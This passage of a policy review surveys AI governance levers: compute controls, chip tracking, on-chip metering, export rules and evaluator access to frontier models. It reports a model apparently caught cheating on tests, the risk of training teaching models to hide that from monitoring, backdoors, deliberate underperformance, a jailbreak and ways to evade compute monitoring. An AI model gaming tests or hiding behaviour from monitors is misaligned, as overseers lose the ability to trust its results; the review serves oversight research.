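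Some of this confusion was already in the documents they sorted, so rearranging the categories can't remove it. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but they define it differently or not at all. Saeri and colleagues also cite a survey in which 26 per cent of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management.

Overlap does little harm in a catalogue, where a lever can appear under two headings. It matters more to someone counting rules, because they may count the same one twice.

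The evidence on gaps is better, at least for the mitigation taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues classified 815 of their 831 measures, or 98 per cent. The remaining 16 included "avoiding hype", testimony to policymakers, and broad conditions such as "safety culture". This result makes the taxonomy look more complete than it may be, because they revised the categories until they fitted measures from these same documents.

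Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, put the taxonomy to a harder test by applying it to what people did after real incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract the responses each article reported. Many responses did not fit the taxonomy, so they added nine subcategories, most of them in four new categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. The new subcategories accounted for 37 to 42 per cent of all labels, depending on the database.

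The two-fifths figure overstates what the original taxonomy missed, because some additions only divide existing headings more finely. The most common addition, investigating an incident, overlaps with testing and incident response. Legal and regulatory action is a clearer omission, and it appears in 34 to 45 per cent of the classified incidents. But newspapers are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet repair by engineers, so these shares probably overstate the role of courts and regulators. Responses to incidents also differ from policy levers, many of which should work before anything goes wrong.

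Even so, the gap is to be expected, because Saeri and colleagues worked mainly from advice on what organizations should do, and lawsuits and fines are actions that others take against an organization. Other schemes also have gaps that follow from their starting points. Curl and Rozenshtein's stages run from the chip to the user, so independent auditors and insurers have no stage of their own, although both appear in the discussion of developers. Maas's personal guess is that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the literature on many of its topics, but no one appears to have measured how many levers the seven stages or the grid leave out.

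### Whether two people would sort alike

Popchanovska and colleagues also provide the best evidence on consistency. Two people independently labelled the responses to 300 incidents, using the same instructions and up to five of the 32 subcategories for each incident. They chose the same set of labels for only 81 incidents, or 27 per cent. This is a strict standard, since a single extra label counts as a failure. Of the labels that at least one of them assigned, both assigned 66 per cent.

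Raw agreement can mislead when a label is rare, because two people who hardly ever use it will agree on nearly every case. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all the subcategories together, the two annotators reached 0.76, which is respectable. For access management, where the mitigation taxonomy puts know-your-customer checks, the figure was 0.70. For protections against conflicts of interest it was only 0.17.

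The language model's labels show how this can happen. The model and one annotator agreed about conflicts of interest in 293 of the 300 incidents, but the kappa was only 0.21 because the label was so rare that chance alone would have produced agreement in 97 per cent of cases. The model did well on most other labels, and overall it agreed with each annotator more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

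These figures suggest that people can apply such a taxonomy fairly consistently with a fixed list and shared instructions, though they will still disagree about many individual cases. However, the figures come from news reports, and levers in policy proposals may be easier or harder to sort. *Beyond Training* also includes a second-rater check, but only of how ready a mechanism is for use, not of whether it is in the right category. The other schemes seem to have no comparable figures. For the cloud check, most people would probably agree that the actor is a cloud provider, but they might well disagree about whether the capacity is verification, security or assessment.

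### Choosing a policy

A classification could pass the first three tests and still not help a lawmaker, just as an alphabetical list of medicines can have no gaps or overlaps without helping a doctor decide what to prescribe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy records which measures exist without evaluating how well they work, what they cost or how they interact. Many of the measures don't specify which risk they are for, and Saeri and colleagues regard matching measures to risks as a critical next step.

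Curl and Rozenshtein's framework is the most useful for this purpose because it starts with the harm. Suppose a lawmaker fears that a foreign group will train a dangerous model on rented American chips. The harm might be irreversible, which favours prevention. American courts can't reach the group, but they can reach the largest cloud providers, and there are only a few of them. These are all reasons to use the cloud check. But the provider would collect sensitive information about many innocent customers, officials could misuse the power to cut companies off, and the group might rent chips elsewhere. If the lawmaker is instead worried about swindlers who use chatbots to write convincing emails, the deployer is a better target, because swindlers never rent a large cluster and the cloud check would do nothing to stop them.

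The framework makes the decision clearer but doesn't settle it, because the seven factors have no weights. Two lawmakers could agree on every point above and still vote differently. Curl and Rozenshtein do recommend strengthening defences where possible, and they argue that a higher chance of detection deters people more than a heavier penalty. That argument would favour spending on the staff who review suspicious customers over raising the fine for a provider that fails to check. There seems to be no study of whether this framework, or any of the others, helps lawmakers make better choices.

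A lever can be classified under several schemes at once. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have done this for more than 1,000 governance documents, using taxonomies that include risks, actors, industry sectors and stages in a system's life. In a similar database of levers, the entry for the cloud check might list compute as its target, verification as its capacity, the cloud provider as its actor and a legal duty as its instrument. A lawmaker could then search by any of these.

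Each extra label adds work and gives people another chance to disagree. If two people independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of four labels, they would agree on all four for only about 41 per cent of levers. A small database with clear rules for borderline cases may therefore be more useful than one that records everything. For the cloud check, the most important rule would be to state whether the customer is renting chips, using a model or buying goods.

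## Compute levers: chips, data centres and cloud providers

The know-your-customer check is one of many levers that act on compute. Compute attracts so many because it is physical, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy for almost nothing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for governing AI through its hardware on this difference. They describe four useful properties:

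- Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide a chip. Nobody can take back an algorithm once its inventor has published it.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

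Some of these advantages weaken after a chip leaves the factory. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and by then its designer may not know who has it. Sastry and colleagues also say that compute is easy to measure, report and verify, but verifying it has proved harder than measuring or reporting it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures.

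Sastry and colleagues describe how compute could be used to support three policy capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, which an international registry of AI chips would improve. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom, for example by giving computing time to researchers working on beneficial uses. Enforcement means making sure developers follow the rules. Under multiparty control, for instance, a risky training run could start only after several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues give four example mechanisms for each capacity but disagree among themselves about which of the twelve, if any, would be desirable.

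Unlike the other categories, allocation covers steering AI development as well as policing it. Computing time for universities fits more naturally here than under "access" in the grid of capacities and targets.

### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, but none for allocation, and rates how ready each one is. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" if it still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. Some mechanisms get two ratings because they have an easier and a harder version.

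| Function | Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud records | Providers use their billing and usage data | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Software recognises AI training from a job's pattern of chip, network and power use | Deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Know-your-customer checks | Providers verify large customers and their purposes | Near-term |
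| Monitoring | Power monitoring | Electricity meters or infrared images reveal large data centres | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Monitoring | On-chip metering | A chip counts its own operations | Requires R&D |
| Monitoring | Chip location checks | Servers time a chip's replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and supply chain tracking | Officials record each chip's history, or search trade data for diversion | Near-term for a registry; deployable for trade data |
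| Verification | Workload attestation | A protected part of the chip certifies facts about a job without revealing its contents | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Proof of training | A developer logs checkpoints that an inspector can replay | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Guarantee processor | A second, sealed processor watches the AI chip and certifies what it did | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Remote attestation with licences | A chip proves its state and needs a renewed certificate to keep working | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against determined attackers |
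| Verification | Multiparty control | Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and factories | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Cloud access control | A provider limits or suspends a customer | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Networking limits | Slow connections stop chips from forming a large cluster | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
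| Enforcement | Off-switches | A chip stops working without regular authorisation | Requires R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote disablement | An authority withholds a licence, and the chip slows down or stops | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Enforcement | Export controls | A government restricts where companies can sell chips | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Compute licensing | Developers must report large training runs or get permission for them | Deployable for reporting; requires R&D in hardware |
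| Enforcement | Upstream supply controls | Governments restrict chipmaking equipment and watch factories | Deployable for equipment; near-term for full production controls |

Nine of the 20 are deployable in at least one version. Only one of the nine, in-person inspection, is a verification mechanism.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, which may lag behind what chip companies and intelligence agencies can do in private. They also measure whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works. Export controls, for example, get the highest rating even though smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past them.

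### What a cloud provider can see

Besides chip-hours, a cloud provider's records show how a customer's chips are connected and how much power and bandwidth they draw. Take again a developer that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it rents them, the bill shows 21.6 million chip-hours, so it cannot have used more than

21.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

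If the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, the true figure is about 3 × 10²⁵, but the provider still gets a useful upper limit without looking at the customer's code. The provider learns nothing about chips the customer owns or rents from a competitor.

The records don't show whether the customer was training a model or simulating the climate. Workload classifiers are designed to infer this from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity. Classifiers trained on data from an MIT supercomputer have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the classifier misclassified 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it would catch 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. False alarms would make up a much smaller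 share of flagged jobs on a cluster used mainly for AI.

The 95 per cent figure also comes from customers who were not trying to hide anything. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers detect training runs disguised as other work.

A know-your-customer check adds the customer's identity to these records, including who owns and runs the customer. Such checks have a precedent in Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers decide when to look more closely at a customer by adding up its chip-hours and setting warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. This would not require access to anyone's data or code.

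Customers can avoid the warnings by splitting their work, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, used the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each, spread across providers so that none saw anything unusual. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but they are competitors, and some are in different countries. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance.

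Suspending a customer's cloud account is probably the fastest form of enforcement. But it has no effect on a company with its own data centre, so levers that rely on cloud providers work best on developers that rent their compute.

### Finding out where a chip is

A location check tests whether a chip is near a trusted computer, known as a landmark server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long the round trip takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip with a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Real signals are slower and take detours, so the chip is probably much closer.

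A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and used it to reply from another machine. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The method therefore lets an honest owner show that a chip is in an approved region, and gives investigators a reason to ask about chips that don't reply in time.

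*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concluded that timing checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. It considered a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap, and estimated that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Later work at CSET mostly supports this. In the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise said his team compared timing checks with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted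 chips per dollar than timing checks. Feldgoise still said that timing checks have serious limitations, and recommended following them up with inspections.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases. This is a good reason to combine location checks with checks on cloud customers rather than abandon them.

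### Counting operations on the chip

Cloud records depend on the provider's honesty. On-chip metering would measure computing use in the hardware itself, so it would also cover companies that own their chips. In a design by James Petrie, the chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Every block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To top it up, the owner needs a licence with a valid digital signature, and the block generates a new random number each time so that nobody can reuse a licence. If the allowance runs out, the block interferes with its circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

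Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as Nvidia's H100, 10,000 blocks would take up at most

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks four times as large would use only 2 per cent of the transistors. Designing the blocks is probably a bigger obstacle than finding space for them.

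Petrie and colleagues also propose putting a single guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it would inspect everything going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if someone defeats it, the whole scheme fails. The design might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published an estimate of how much. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in the H100. Engineers built these for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they would be much better suited to monitoring cooperative companies than to catching cheats.

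Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Replacing enough of the old chips with new ones would then take about another 4 years. A developer could keep using unmetered chips during those five and a half to eight years.

Ansari's taxonomy lists Petrie's blocks as a meter, as part of a licensing scheme and as an off-switch. It also lists the guarantee processor under several headings. Building all 20 mechanisms would therefore take fewer than 20 separate engineering projects. For example, a government that funded the development of a meter could get most of an off-switch from the same work.

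### Proving what a chip ran

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what hardware or software is running. Nvidia's H100 chip already offers it commercially. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture, and when the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It then issues a report on its own state, which a protected part of the server's main processor can verify. This protected part, called a trusted execution environment, is meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. In principle, a developer could use it to prove that a model got a particular result on a particular safety test without revealing the model's weights.

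Ansari reported in April 2026 that trusted execution environments did not yet cover jobs spread over many AI chips. They could therefore certify a small test but not a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors, for example by exploiting flaws in how the processor handles data or by disturbing its voltage. Nvidia designed its protections to isolate cloud customers from one another, and they do not defend the chip against someone who can open it.

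How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. A company trying to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing protections can largely deal with. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to extract its keys. A government with a specialised laboratory could edit a chip's circuits directly, but editing thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Such a government would do better to plant a flaw in every chip in a production run, during design or manufacture.

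Ansari concludes that treaty hardware must make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and must leave traces when a government cheats, but does not have to be tamper-proof. Similarly, international nuclear inspectors look for evidence of tampering that they may not be able to prevent. This standard is more realistic than trying to prevent all tampering, but it works only if inspectors can examine the chips afterwards.

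### Which levers suit which agreements

Ansari matches the 20 mechanisms to four settings. Domestic regulation is the easiest, because a government can order companies within its borders to cooperate. The government can use cloud records, workload classification, customer checks and reporting duties, all of which are ready or nearly ready to deploy. Companies that regulate themselves voluntarily can use some of the same tools, but a company acting alone won't change chip design across the industry or share customer lists with its competitors.

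An agreement between two rivals, such as the United States and China, needs evidence that each side can check without trusting the other. Location checks, remote attestation, and controls on exports and chipmaking equipment suit such an agreement best. A multilateral treaty needs more than these measures, because its inspectors would have to confirm how governments were using their own chips. Ansari proposes on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches, backed by physical inspections and control of the supply chain.

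The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaty verification are the least mature. The first four on that list all require R&D, while many of the tools that work today depend on cloud providers obeying the law. A treaty could still take effect before all of them are ready, because inspections, power monitoring and some supply chain controls are available now. These could show how many large data centres a country has and roughly how much power each uses, but little about what the chips inside are computing.

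Waiting is risky because governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari estimates that this leverage may weaken by about 2032 if distributed training and chipmaking in restricted countries advance quickly, and by about 2036 if they don't. A programme that began in 2026 would reach wide deployment between late 2031 and 2034, so only the fastest version would meet the 2032 date. These dates are rough, but they support starting the engineering before a treaty is negotiated.

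### Export controls and smuggled chips

Export controls are the most developed compute lever. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls, but many chips have been smuggled despite them. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the schemes that investigators discovered.

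*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for AI chip diversion, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Carlo Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (*Fortune*, 2026) contrasts two statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was taking place. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (*Reason*, 2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials were already hiding tracking devices in some shipments by August 2025.

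Renting is an easier way around the controls than smuggling, since a Chinese company can use chips that never enter China. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers any customer with a Chinese parent company.

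"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting chips between buildings. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

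The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. Although it is formally an export control, it will work only if data centres carry out something close to a know-your-customer check.

Congress may soon add more controls. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*,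 2026), but the bill had not passed as of 9 December.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks, but it may also allow weaker methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they expected. That objection seems right, and the department could address it by requiring surprise visits or timing checks. The deadline looks achievable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that could be in place in about a year.

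### Objections to governing through compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. They can distil a large model into a small one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally. Some abilities now come from compute used at inference, which a count of training operations does not include. A lever that covers only the largest training runs will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will find a way around any single point of control.

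Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They want compute controls to cover only industrial-scale computing, and say that small but dangerous models need other measures. If new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, compute levers can still give a government some warning before smaller models catch up. How much warning depends on how quickly efficiency improves, and a fixed limit could become outdated within a few years.

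Distributed training is a more direct threat to detection. A developer could spread a run over many small sites instead of using one enormous data centre. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, leaving little network traffic to detect. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position, and thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

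Models of that size are small compared with frontier models, though, and it is unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with them. Spreading the work out also does little, if anything, to reduce the number of chips required. Mueller's argument therefore applies mainly to workload classifiers and networking limits, which would become much less effective. Export controls and a chip registry would still apply to every chip involved.

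The surveillance objection applies even if the controls work as intended, since an oppressive government could use a chip registry to find and punish people it dislikes. Excluding small users, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would protect most individuals and universities. Counting chip-hours instead of inspecting code would also be less intrusive, but both measures would limit what a regulator can verify.

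Many governments would also refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch off. The nuclear inspectorate often proposed as a model has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The more modest Chip Security Act does not require kill switches or geofencing, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which was written by supporters of the bill. Foreign buyers who accept that assurance might still dislike having to report a chip's location under American law. China has objected to all three measures in the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

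Strict controls might also give China more reason to make its own chips, which would eventually end the concentration of supply that compute governance depends on. The evidence that looser controls would prevent this is weak. The United States has allowed some sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's push to replace American technology.

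## Access to models and protection of their weights

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to two AI models rather than to chips. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company removed access the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order worked because customers could reach the models only over the internet, and it would have had almost no effect if they had held the weights.

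Control over a finished model depends on who may test it, who may use it, and who may hold its weights. These permissions can differ widely for the same model. For example, a developer may let hundreds of millions of people use a model, give a few outside evaluators a week to test it, and let nobody else hold the weights.

### What an outside evaluator can see

An evaluator testing a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that support into access to the model, information about it, and time.

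Black-box access allows only queries, but the developer can also show the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), switch off the filters around the model, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version is valuable because an evaluator learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

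Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to change it. For example, the evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 500 times has a

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

chance of never seeing it, but one with log-probabilities can read the small probability directly. Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden.

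White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter everything inside the model and retrain it towards any objective. This is the best way to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, because an evaluator limited to queries would have to find that input by chance. White-box access would also let outsiders use the internal probes for deception that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

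A developer can share information about its training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards. For test results, the minimum might be a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and margins of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

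Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control over filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internals and filters, and retraining towards any objective |
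| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, and how safeguards work | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What an evaluator can find | Obvious vulnerabilities | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and weaknesses in safeguards | Hidden behaviours, and signs that a model is underperforming on purpose |
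| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or cases where release depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code offers three standards for appropriate access but does not specify what they require in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels correspond to these standards. They add that following best practice may not be enough to comply, and that they could judge current practice only from what companies had published.

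AL2 may also be further from current practice than the phrase "state of the art" suggests. Developers have offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and details of their filters, but to different people at different times, so it is not clear that any evaluator has had all of these together. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that these methods find more comes from open-weight models.

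More of one element of access does not necessarily make up for less of another. Complete information about the training data won't reveal a backdoor if the evaluator can only query the model, and a large set of internal reports is not much use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

### Time and the terms of access

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release. Charnock and colleagues found no case of a developer giving evaluators more than 20 business days. By their table, the access time for the Claude evaluations fell short of even AL1.

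With three weeks or less of access, evaluators can usually run their existing tests, but they rarely have time to design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A longer period can delay the release and takes up the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during that period, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

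METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it access to a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the model's coding tools, and answers to a questionnaire. All the model access on this list is black-box. It allowed METR to catch the model cheating on tests, but not to find out whether further training would remove such behaviour or merely teach later models to hide it from OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that answering this would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which even white-box access to a model does not provide. The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 might provide it, depending on what the companies let evaluators see.

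METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own information or leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions, and acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. An evaluator in this position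 may have excellent access and still be reluctant to press a developer, because the developer can decline to take part next time. Access levels do not reflect this weakness, and only a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw would remove it.

### From internal use to open weights

Far more people use a model than test it. A developer can release a model in four broad ways, each leaving the developer with less control than the one before.

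| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own AI agents | Monitor all use, change the model or shut it down | Very little |
| Restricted release | Vetted organisations | Check who customers are, monitor them and withdraw access | Direct control over who uses a customer's account |
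| Public interface | Almost anyone | Filter requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model | Vetting most users in advance, and keeping outputs away from competitors who want to distil the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish warnings and improved versions | Monitoring, enforceable filters, bans and recall |

Internal use gives the developer the most control and outsiders the least information. It can still be unsafe, as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's own agents showed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine developers, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would take effect too late to require this assessment.

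Restricted release became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became common. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning and expected other models to catch up soon. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, every member was using the model at large scale within weeks. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

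Even when a developer vets its customers, other people may gain access to the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that, on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. A developer can at least cut off a misused account, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

A developer can also release the same model with two levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Mythos scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific work and Fable scored 74.6, so the safeguards appear to have little effect on ordinary scientific use. The gap is probably much larger on the main cybersecurity tests, for which Anthropic does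 not give a Fable score.

Governments can also use a developer's control over a hosted model. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

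About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were.

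Both companies objected to the process. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such limits should not become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Both companies had lost business, but Anthropic's complaint has some force, because the government removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people without giving the company a detailed written reason.

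A government has far fewer options once a developer publishes a model's weights. It can still restrict chips, monitor marketplaces that sell dangerous materials, or prosecute people who misuse the model. The developer has to build its safeguards into the model before release, by filtering harmful content out of the training data or, if researchers can make it work, by making the model resist harmful retraining.

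### Protecting the weights from theft

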